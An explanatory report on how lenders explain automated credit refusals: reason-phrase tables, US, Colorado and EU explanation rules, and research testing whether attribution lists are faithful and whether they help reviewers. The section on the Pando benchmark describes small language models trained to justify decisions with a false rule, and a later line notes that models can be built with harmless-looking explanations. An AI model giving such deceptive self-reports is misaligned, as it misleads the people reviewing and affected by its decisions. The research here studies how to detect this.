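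All three columns are Shapley values with the sign reversed. As with the regression described earlier, a factor's score is the applicant's figure minus the reference group's average. The reference group can be all applicants, those who barely passed, or one imaginary person with full marks on everything. Lenders therefore faced the problem of choosing a reference input well before it had a name in explanation software.

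A model made of hundreds of decision trees doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender can't apply the CFPB's two methods to it directly. SHAP scores measured against average applicants extend the same calculation to such models, which is probably the lender's best argument for using them. But the commentary doesn't mention Shapley values, and a lender can't easily show that results are "substantially similar" to a scorecard's without a scorecard to compare them with.

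### From Shapley values to phrases

The software still has to turn scores into words. A lender usually keeps a table that links each input column to a reason phrase, often through a numbered reason code. In the invented example below, the model predicts risk, so positive scores count against the applicant.

| Input column | Shapley value | Reason phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Current card balance as a share of the limit | +10 | Card balances |
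| Change in card balance over six months | −6 | Card balances |
| Number of missed payments | +7 | Missed payments |
| Age of oldest account | +5 | Length of credit history |
| Income | −9 | Income |

A program that ranks the columns by the size of their effect and prints the top two phrases will give "card balances, income", even though the applicant's income lowered her risk by 9 points. She will assume that she earns too little, and may look for a better-paid job before applying again. She couldn't see the error from the letter, because the regulation lets lenders name a factor without giving its direction. The lender has to remove favourable factors before ranking the rest.

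Doing that gives "card balances, missed payments". If the lender first adds up the scores of columns that share a phrase, card balances score only 4, and the list becomes "missed payments, length of credit history". Her high balance raised the risk more than anything else in her file, but it drops off the list because the balance has been falling. When two columns can move the risk in opposite directions, separate phrases are safer, in this case "current card balance" and "change in card balance".

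A phrase that states a direction can also be false for a particular applicant. Most models treat a longer credit history as better, so a table might translate any harmful score for that column as "credit history too short". But a flexible model may have also learned that very old accounts are slightly riskier, and an applicant with a 40-year history would then get a letter with a false reason. The neutral phrase "length of credit history" would be accurate, though the applicant might not believe it. A program can catch such cases by checking whether the applicant's value is above or below the reference group's before choosing the wording.

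Some reasons are accurate but give the applicant nothing to do. She can pay down a card, but she can only wait for her oldest account to age. If the lender moves up the factors she can change, it is describing how to get approved instead of why it refused her. Huang and Grote's distinction between contesting a decision and recourse suggests putting that advice in a separate paragraph. A lender that mixes advice with its reasons risks breaking the commentary's rule against leaving out a principal reason.

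The opposite problem is listing too many reasons. With the loan rule described earlier, a program that always gives four reasons would include recent enquiries in the refused applicant's list. Enquiries are "actually scored", but they never change that lender's decisions, so it would be hard to call them a principal reason.

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, the US research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford compared seven companies' explanation tools for lenders with open-source methods, using models that decide who gets credit. Some tools could reliably identify inputs related to a refusal, even for complex models, but no tool was best at every task. The results are encouraging for lenders who want to use complex models, but they support particular tools used carefully, not every product sold as SHAP. Even a tool that identifies the right inputs can produce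 a bad letter if the phrase table gives the wrong wording for them.

### The federal rules in 2026

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addresses whether Regulation B still applies when lenders can't easily tell why a machine learning model refused someone. In its announcement of the circular, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms.

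In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample letters when none of those reasons accurately or specifically described why the model had refused someone. This matters for phrase tables because a lender that starts using a new kind of data may be tempted to assign it to the nearest existing phrase.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, so lenders and courts can no longer treat them as the bureau's current view. The withdrawal didn't change Regulation B or its commentary, and neither contains an exception for complex models. A lender still has to disclose the factors it actually scored. But the withdrawal did remove the explicit statement that difficulty in finding those factors is no excuse.

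The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026, but the changes did not concern the duty to give reasons. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's statement of the rule's scope lists the same three subjects. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer-law organisation NCLC, reports that the rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and that a lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeks to have it struck down.

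The change could still affect how lenders use attribution scores. The effects test gave lenders a legal reason to run conditional Shapley scores to look for proxies for race. That reason is now weaker under this federal law, although other laws may still apply.

### Colorado's new act

Colorado law goes further than Regulation B in several ways, and covers jobs, housing, education and other services as well as credit. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, replaces the state's 2024 AI law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The bill applies to a system if its output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects the outcome. After a refusal or other adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to describe, in plain language, the decision and the system's role in it. The company must also explain how to get further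 information, correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

The act itself doesn't require the company to send the applicant the principal reasons, but the draft rules would. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would require those reasons "with specificity". Citing internal standards would not be enough, just as it isn't under Regulation B, but "credit score and length of employment" would be.

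The August draft also covers reasons that a model produces. Suppose a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit because software rates her likelihood of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to disclose the 82 and the data behind it, in this example her rental history and credit score. If the reason was an inference about her, such as her social class, the landlord would have to name the inference and the facts it came from. If the landlord listed only "property risk score", the tenant would not see the entries she could check.

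National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that a company would not comply with the August draft if it couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons. Described this way, the requirement is close to the position the CFPB withdrew. An October draft, described in National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), added that companies must identify any factor that automatically disqualified the applicant and say what was missing from an incomplete file.

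Lenders may be able to use one letter for both sets of rules, because the act accepts a federal credit notice that also meets the state's requirements. A letter that meets only Regulation B probably wouldn't qualify, since it doesn't have to describe the model's role or explain how to request a human review. At a hearing in October, financial firms complained about duplicate and possibly conflicting duties, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

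National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the department adopted its rules on 19 November and that they become final 20 days after publication. The rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection. A company that refuses a request for human review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence.

For now, though, the state can't enforce the act. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge approved a delay that both sides had requested, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The order also covers laws that replace the 2024 one. xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general can't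 enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Counting from 19 November, xAI has until 17 December to file, though it may decide not to.

The order matters more than it would for most laws because only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the act gives applicants no new right to sue. Even after the order lifts, enforcement may be light at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the department's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise doesn't bind the department or give companies anything definite to plan around.

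### Europe's duties to explain

European law puts more weight on how the decision was reached. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered how this right applies to credit checks. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check.

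The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into her result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

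The suggestion amounts to giving a counterfactual input. The lender could write to the scorecard applicant that full marks for card use would have raised her total from 110 to 150, enough to pass. Under the US rule, the lender could just write "card use", because it needn't explain how a factor counted. That probably wouldn't satisfy the court, because she still wouldn't know how the lender used her data.

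Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rely on certain systems on the act's high-risk list, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies even when a human is involved, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little for consumer loans. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems on this list until as late as 2 December 2027.

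Member states must apply the revised Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026. Under it, when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a loan applicant can repay, the applicant can ask for human intervention. That includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her own view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. Because it is a directive, each country puts these rights into its own law, so the exact procedure may differ.

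### One decision, two lists

The applicant and the internal reviewer need different things from a refusal letter, even though sending both the same one would be convenient. The applicant needs a few reasons in plain words, the values on record so that she can spot an error, and instructions for disputing them. She doesn't need the model's scores, because she is checking facts about her own life.

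Colorado's act defines meaningful human review of a refusal as review by a trained person who can override the decision, looks at the primary evidence and doesn't simply defer to the system. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the system's intended use, limitations and categories of inputs, and the principal factors behind its output. The statute therefore guarantees the principal factors to the reviewer, while the applicant's right to reasons depends on the rules.

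The reviewer should also see the favourable factors that the lender removed from the letter. In the Shapley example, these were a good income and a falling card balance. They may be grounds for overturning the refusal, even though they don't explain it. For the same reason, the reviewer should see factors that narrowly missed the list.

For a reviewer checking possible errors, the comparison with the maximum becomes useful after all. The scorecard applicant is 40 points short of the pass mark. Her losses against the maximum show the most that correcting any one entry could add:

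| Entry that may be wrong | Most points a correction could add | Could it reverse the refusal alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | No |
| Card use | 40 | Yes, just |
| Length of credit history | 60 | Yes |
| Recent enquiries | 20 | No |

Length of history came last in both lists based on averages, so a letter giving two reasons would omit it. But if the lender has missed one of the applicant's old accounts, correcting the length of her history alone could get her the loan. A reviewer who has only the letter would look at card use and either payment history or enquiries, and might never check how long her history is.

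## Testing whether the listed factors are the real ones

A refusal letter can meet every rule about wording and still name the wrong factors. Neither the applicant nor a reviewer can tell by reading it, because an unfaithful list may sound as plausible as a faithful one. Researchers test lists in two main ways. They change the listed inputs and see what happens to the output, or they train a model on a rule they chose, so they know which factors the list should name.

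### Removing the listed factors, or everything else

*ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven text datasets for testing explanations, uses two removal tests. If m(x) is the probability the model assigns to its original answer for input x, and r is the listed part of x, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good list scores high on the first test, because removing the real factors should greatly lower the model's confidence in its answer. It scores low on the second, because the real factors alone should be nearly enough to produce that answer.

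The same tests work on the loan rule's risk score. The refused applicant scores 62, and the table compares two possible lists of factors for her. A is the missed payment, B is high card use and D is recent enquiries.

| List | Risk without the listed facts | Fall | Risk with only the listed facts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 24 | 38 | 38 | 24 |
| A and B | 32 | 30 | 54 | 8 |

The list {A, D} does best on the first test, and {A, B} does best on the second. Only {A, B} reproduces the refusal, since the lender refuses at 50. {A, B} does worse on the first test because her short credit history can substitute for card use.

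Testing the decision instead of the risk gives a clearer result, but it also has a weakness. Removing either pair turns the refusal into an approval, so both lists pass the first test, as would any other list containing the missed payment. The second test reveals the padding in {A, D}, because those two facts alone lead to an approval.

Longer lists have an advantage. A list of all four facts gets a perfect result on both tests, with falls of 62 and 0, so only lists of the same length can be compared fairly. *ERASER* averages results over lists of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and reports results for random rankings for comparison.

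*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) considers a third test, infidelity, and finds that the three disagree. Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the change in output when a tester alters the inputs. In the loan example, the result depends on which alterations the tester makes. If she removes one fact at a time, the one-at-a-time scores of 30, 0, 0 and 8 predict every change exactly, while the Shapley values of 30, 12, 12 and 8 are off by 12 points for both card use and short history. If she removes random sets of facts, the Shapley values have the lower average squared error, 72 against 144 for the one-at-a-time scores.

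Removal tests are still common despite these problems. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to six language models, measuring how much the log-probability of a fixed response falls when the top-ranked tokens are removed.

### Inputs the model has never met

A photograph with most of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in a model's training data. If the output changes, it may be because the picture is unfamiliar to the model, not because important pixels are missing.

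This effect can be very large, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on pictures like these.

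The replacement value matters as well. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with this value, and investigates why. The same can happen in the loan tests. Suppose the tester fills in missing facts from a typical young applicant, who has a short credit history and nothing else on file. Keeping only A and D now leaves a short history in the file too, so the risk stays at 62 and the fall is 0. The fall for {A, B} is still 8. The list {A, D} now scores best on both tests and reproduces the refusal, although neither the applicant nor the lending rule has changed.

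*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for testing a model with the same kinds of altered inputs it was trained on. A lender could make this possible by blanking out random fields in some of its training files, but it would have to do so before it starts using the model.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a solution. Their test, ROAR (short for RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

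1. Score every pixel in every training and test picture with the attribution method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels, such as 10% or 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The further it falls, the better the method did at finding informative pixels.

The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put those four last. Removing inputs in that order without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held up until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

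On three collections of photographs, plain gradients and integrated gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine 15 noisy versions of the same estimate did far better than random. One averages the squares of the estimates and the other takes their variance.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the model that produced the scores, which matters when inputs carry the same information. In the late-fee example, missed payments and late fees always occurred together, and the lender's rule used only missed payments. If a tester removes missed payments and retrains, the new model will use late fees instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then rate the missed payment as uninformative, although it adds 30 points to the risk in the lender's own model. Removing both inputs would reveal the redundancy, because accuracy would drop, but it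 wouldn't show which one the lender's model uses.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another flaw in ROAR. Blurring a map of pixel scores can't add information about the model, because it doesn't use the model. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a different smoothing filter did so in 74. This is probably because blurred maps remove solid patches. When the researchers removed half of each bird photograph at random, without using any information about a model, retrained accuracy was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a rectangle.

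Unlike pixels, the fields of a loan form have no neighbours to blur, but Song and colleagues also give a proof that doesn't depend on pictures. It uses two random yes/no inputs, the first of which always equals the correct answer. Always ranking the first input highest gives the best possible ROAR result, even for a model that uses the second. A method can therefore score well on ROAR by naming inputs that predict the outcome, even if the model didn't use them.

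ROAR is more useful for choosing an attribution method than for checking one applicant's list, since it gives a single result for a whole dataset. It also requires the training data, which an office that buys its model from a supplier may not have.

### Pando: models with planted rules

Zhong and colleagues avoid these problems by training each model to follow a known rule. Their benchmark, Pando, consists of 720 small language models that make yes/no decisions from ten named fields. The models decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Each rule is a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of the ten fields. For example, a three-field rule might depend on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and whether the estimated risk is above 70.

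The models also differ in the explanations they learned to give. A third learned only to answer yes or no. Another third learned to add the true reason. The rest learned to decide by the true rule but justify their decisions with a false one, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the first. There are 20 models for each combination of subject, number of fields and type of explanation.

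For each model, an investigator, the language model GPT-5.1, sees ten cases with the model's decisions and one tool's output for those cases, then writes down what it thinks the rule is. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 new cases. To get a self-report, the researchers start the small model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue for ten tokens.

One measure of success is accuracy on the new cases, which, like the Normalized Simulatability Gain, rewards information that helps predict the model. The other is field F1, which compares the fields in the investigator's rule with those in the planted rule:

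field F1 = 2 × (correct fields named) / (fields named + fields in the planted rule)

If the planted rule uses three fields and the investigator names four, two of which are correct, the F1 score is 4/7, or 57%. The table gives average F1 scores, with 90% confidence intervals of about 3 to 4 points either way.

| Ten examples plus | Trained without explanations | Trained to explain truthfully | Trained to explain falsely |
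|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6% | 60.1% | 64.2% |
| The model's self-report | 65.7% | 80.5% | 56.2% |
| Gradients | 73.6% | 71.4% | 73.7% |
| RelP | 78.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 63.2% | 58.2% | 64.7% |
| Circuit trace | 60.2% | 57.0% | 65.6% |

RelP, which estimates each field's influence from a modified backward pass, did about equally well whatever the models had learned to say. The value of self-reports depended entirely on how the models had been trained. Truthful reports gave the best result in the table, but with false reports the investigator did worse than with the ten examples alone. The false reports also introduced specific errors into the investigator's rules, which mentioned fields from the false rule at a rate of 21.8%, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. An office that hasn't tested its model can't know which of these results to expect from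 its self-reports.

Controlling the explanations in this way also makes the test fairer to cheap methods. If an investigator can learn the rule by asking the model, an expensive internal tool may get credit for information that was already available. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information about the model's answer to a new case that the tool adds to the examples and the self-report. If a tool only repeats what they reveal, I and the gain are both zero.

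RelP improved accuracy much less than it improved the naming of fields. For models trained without explanations, it raised accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7%. With four-field rules, it raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%, not far above guessing. To predict a decision, the investigator needs to know which fields matter, what their cut-offs are (70 for risk, for example), and how the cut-offs combine. A human reviewer may likewise have a correct list of factors and still be unable to predict the model's decision on the next applicant.

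Zhong and colleagues explain the poor results of most internal tools by what their scores depend on. Whether a field was part of the planted rule accounted for 55.5% of the variation in field scores for RelP, 19% for gradients, and about 2% or less for the sparse-autoencoder scores. Some sparse-autoencoder scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, regardless of the rule, much as the BMW features were active whether or not the brand mattered. The circuit traces may also have done badly because they were so long, even after heavy cutting.

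The researchers then had an AI coding agent try to improve on these methods. It tested 78 variants in about 25 hours. On subjects it hadn't used for development, its best variant raised F1 from RelP's 77.5% to 80.5%, mainly by presenting the information better. The agent found no new source of information inside the models.

Pando's models are small by current standards, at 2 billion parameters, and their rules are short and use clearly labelled fields. A large model reading a bank statement and two letters may rely on factors that don't correspond to any single field. The F1 figures are for a general rule worked out from ten cases, so they don't show how often the list for one case would be right. Zhong and colleagues argue that the simplicity makes the negative results more worrying, because tools that fail here are unlikely to succeed on harder models. That is reasonable for the versions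 they tested, although a tool designed for large models might do better on them. The good results for gradients and RelP are less certain to carry over to harder models.

### When methods disagree

Offices rarely have a planted rule to check against, so many people compare several explanation methods instead. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two methods disagree about whether bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan refusal.

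The data scientists usually looked at the top five to ten factors, so Krishna and colleagues measured agreement on short lists:

feature agreement = (number of factors in both top-k lists) / k

They also defined a stricter measure, rank agreement, which counts a factor only if it has the same position in both lists. In the loan example, removing facts one at a time gives A and D as the top two factors. Shapley values give A and B, after a tie between B and the short history is broken in B's favor. Both measures equal 1/2, because the missed payment (A) comes first in both lists and the second entries differ.

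The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For a network that predicts reoffending from seven inputs, agreement on the top five was higher, but two random lists of five from seven inputs would share about 71% of their entries on average. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods also ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 inputs.

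The choice of units can matter as much as the choice of method. LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top factors on photographs divided into patches. But on single pixels, the rankings from integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.001 with those from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture.

Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

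More recent results are mixed. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared how SHAP and LIME ranked credit risk factors by importance across many cases. The two methods shared eight of their top ten factors, but LIME's top factor, owning a home, came eleventh in SHAP's ranking. A list naming only the top factor would therefore have depended on which method was used.

Sarpong and Commey suggest checking for ordinary causes before treating a disagreement between two methods as real. Both methods should explain the same output in the same units, use the same reference input, and fill in missing values the same way. The analyst should then rerun each method with more samples to see how much of the difference is noise. The two loan lists fail this check because removing one fact at a time and calculating Shapley values measure different things, though both sets of scores are correct.

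*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to interactions between factors and correlations in the data, and looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree. The loan rule has two such groups. Among applicants without a short history, the rule is the sum 30A + 24B + 8D, so removal and Shapley values give the same scores. Among those with a short history, the rule is 24 + 30A + 8D, and the methods agree again. Our applicant is in the second group, where the methods agree only because everyone in the comparison has a short history. Both give card use and short history a score of 0 and rank enquiries second.

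*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains a model so that explanation methods agree more. This may make the model easier to explain, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, since two methods can share the same mistake. A developer can also build a model that makes harmful decisions but whose explanations look harmless.

### Same decisions, different models

Comparing explanations from two models that make the same decisions is an even weaker check. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 such comparisons on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the correlation between the two rankings of factors was below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different types of model. In one example, a tree-based model and a regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in the tree-based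 model and age in the regression. Each explanation can be faithful to its own model, so the disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong.

Retraining the same type of model can also change the list. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, a credit model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Over 20 retrainings with different random starting points, income can rank first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half.

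They prove that when factors are correlated in this way, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable across retrainings and complete (ranking every pair). Suppose that of two equally good models, one relies more on income and the other more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one and the debt ratio first for the other, so it isn't stable. It can stay the same only if it leaves the two factors tied. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties, which reduces reversals to below 1%.

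Averaging is useful to a bank that wants to know which factors generally matter in its data. It is less suitable for a refusal letter, because the decision came from only one model. If that model relied on the applicant's debt ratio, a letter based on the average of 25 models could name a factor that played little part in her refusal. The instability is still worth reporting to the bank, which might not want its reasons to depend on a random starting point.

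### What scores alone cannot show

Even a correct score may not answer the reviewer's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores, like Shapley values, add up to the whole change from the average reference output. It is linear if, when a model is just a sum of separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect.

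Suppose, for example, that two lenders each score applicants on income alone, and a higher score makes approval more likely. Both use two reference applicants, one earning 20,000 and the other 80,000.

| Income | First lender's score | Second lender's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (reference) | 40 | 40 |
| 49,000 | 58 | 62 |
| 50,000 (applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| 51,000 | 62 | 58 |
| 80,000 (reference) | 60 | 60 |

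The average reference score is 50, so income gets an attribution score of +10 for both lenders. But a small pay rise would help the applicant with the first lender and hurt her with the second. The attribution score doesn't show this difference because it depends on the reference applicants and the applicant herself, not on anyone earning slightly more or less.

The theorem says that this can happen with any score. For a sufficiently flexible type of model, such as a neural network, and for any attribution score and any behaviour near the case, there is a model that has both. Someone who sees only the score and has to guess whether the output rises or falls with the input can therefore do no better than chance in the worst case:

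sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here, sensitivity is the share of correct guesses when the output falls, and specificity is the share when it rises. Guessing by coin toss makes the two add up to exactly 1. A score of zero is no more reliable, since it doesn't show that the model ignores the input.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on five tables of data, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images. They tried to tell from the scores whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

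Explanation is still possible despite the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to weighted sums, where a score correctly shows an input's effect, and gradients reliably answer questions about very small changes. It concerns inputs that vary gradually, such as income, so it doesn't directly cover the four yes/no facts in the loan rule. Most importantly, it applies only to someone who has the scores and can't run the model again.

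Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered cases to find out. For a single input, they show that n runs at random nearby values detect a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is how far the input may move, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. To detect a 1% change in output when an input moves by up to 5%, with a steepest slope of 1, five runs succeed 92% of the time. Checking ten inputs that may all change together takes about 20,000 runs for a success rate above 90%, because the number of combinations grows so quickly.

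## What reviewers do with a short list of factors

Even a list that names the right factors may not help the person who reads it. Experiments on whether explanations help seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. Some measure how well people predict what the model will do, while others measure how often people make the right decision themselves when they have the AI's advice. The most important measure for oversight is how often people reject wrong advice, and a list can lower that rate while raising average accuracy.

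### How better accuracy can hide over-reliance

Suppose a bank's model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications, and a loan officer makes the final decision. She reviews one batch with only the model's recommendation, and a similar batch with a top-factor list as well.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and list |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice | 64 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
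| Correct decisions | 76 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% |

With the list, the officer overrules the model less often. She makes ten more correct decisions where its advice was good and four fewer where it was bad, so her accuracy rises by 6 points. But she now lets through 12 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 8.

Whether accuracy rises depends on how good the model is:

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

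where p is the share of cases the model gets right, a is how often the officer accepts correct advice, and r is how often she rejects wrong advice. The list raises a from 0.8 to 0.925 and lowers r from 0.6 to 0.4. This improves her accuracy if the model is right more than about 62% of the time and reduces it otherwise. Two studies of the same list could therefore reach opposite conclusions just because they used different models.

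An officer who accepted every recommendation would catch no mistakes but would still score 80, compared with her 76 without the list. When the AI is better at the task than people are, anything that makes them accept its recommendations more often will improve their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in earlier experiments that seemed to support explanations. In one, people judged someone's income category correctly 65% of the time alone and 73% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone scored 75%. In another, on the nutritional content of food, the figures were 46%, 74% and 75%.

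Many researchers therefore look for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. This is a harder test, but it doesn't measure over-reliance either. The officer with the list scores 82 and the model alone scores 80, even though she misses more of its mistakes than before. If the model were right 95% of the time and her habits stayed the same, she would still overrule 7.5% of its correct advice. She would then score about 90, and the bank would get better decisions from the model alone.

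### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether short lists help people predict a model's outputs. They ran 39 tests with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs, then predicted them again after seeing explanations. One kind of explanation listed LIME's five highest-scoring factors with their weights. In the tests on new cases, half of the model's outputs were wrong, so students couldn't do well just by working out the true answer.

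LIME's lists raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, for a model that predicts from a table of personal data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They raised it by only 1 point for a model that rates film reviews. The rules found by Anchors raised accuracy by 5 points for the income model and 2 for the review model, but neither gain was statistically significant. Showing students four kinds of explanation together didn't clearly help either.

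LIME's gain on tabular data is the best direct evidence that top-factor lists help people predict AI decisions, but it isn't strong. Each combination of method and data had only about four tests, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 20 points. With ten combinations, there would be roughly a 13% chance of at least one result this significant even if no method worked.

The model rated one of the film reviews, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive, but switched to negative when three words changed. LIME's list included all three, but each had a weight below 0.04, while the formula's starting value was 0.91. A student reading the list had no reason to expect that changing those words would reverse the rating.

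More recently, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested a language model's explanations of its own answers. Twenty-eight people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a related one, with and without its explanation. Their accuracy was 61.4% without the explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

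The effect varied with the kind of follow-up question. When the follow-up added relevant facts to the original question, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When it reversed an assumption, as in asking about a president after a question about a king, accuracy rose only from 36% to 40%, still worse than chance. People did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Sometimes they abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

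Hong and Roth also asked language models to make the predictions. Explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger model's by about 15, although these averages also include explanations by two other models. The models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues also used language models as predictors when they found gains from self-explanations, so human reviewers may benefit much less.

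### Deciding with the AI's advice

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help with the decision itself. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that blindly following the AI would gain little. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer questions from a US law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right. Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the AI was. Some also saw an explanation, which for reviews highlighted the words that most supported the recommendation.

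On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the advice and confidence figure, and 88% with highlighted words as well. Advice also helped in the other two tasks, and explanations again added no significant improvement. Although the averages were similar, people who saw explanations for the beer reviews and law questions did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, because the explanations made them more likely to agree with it in both cases.

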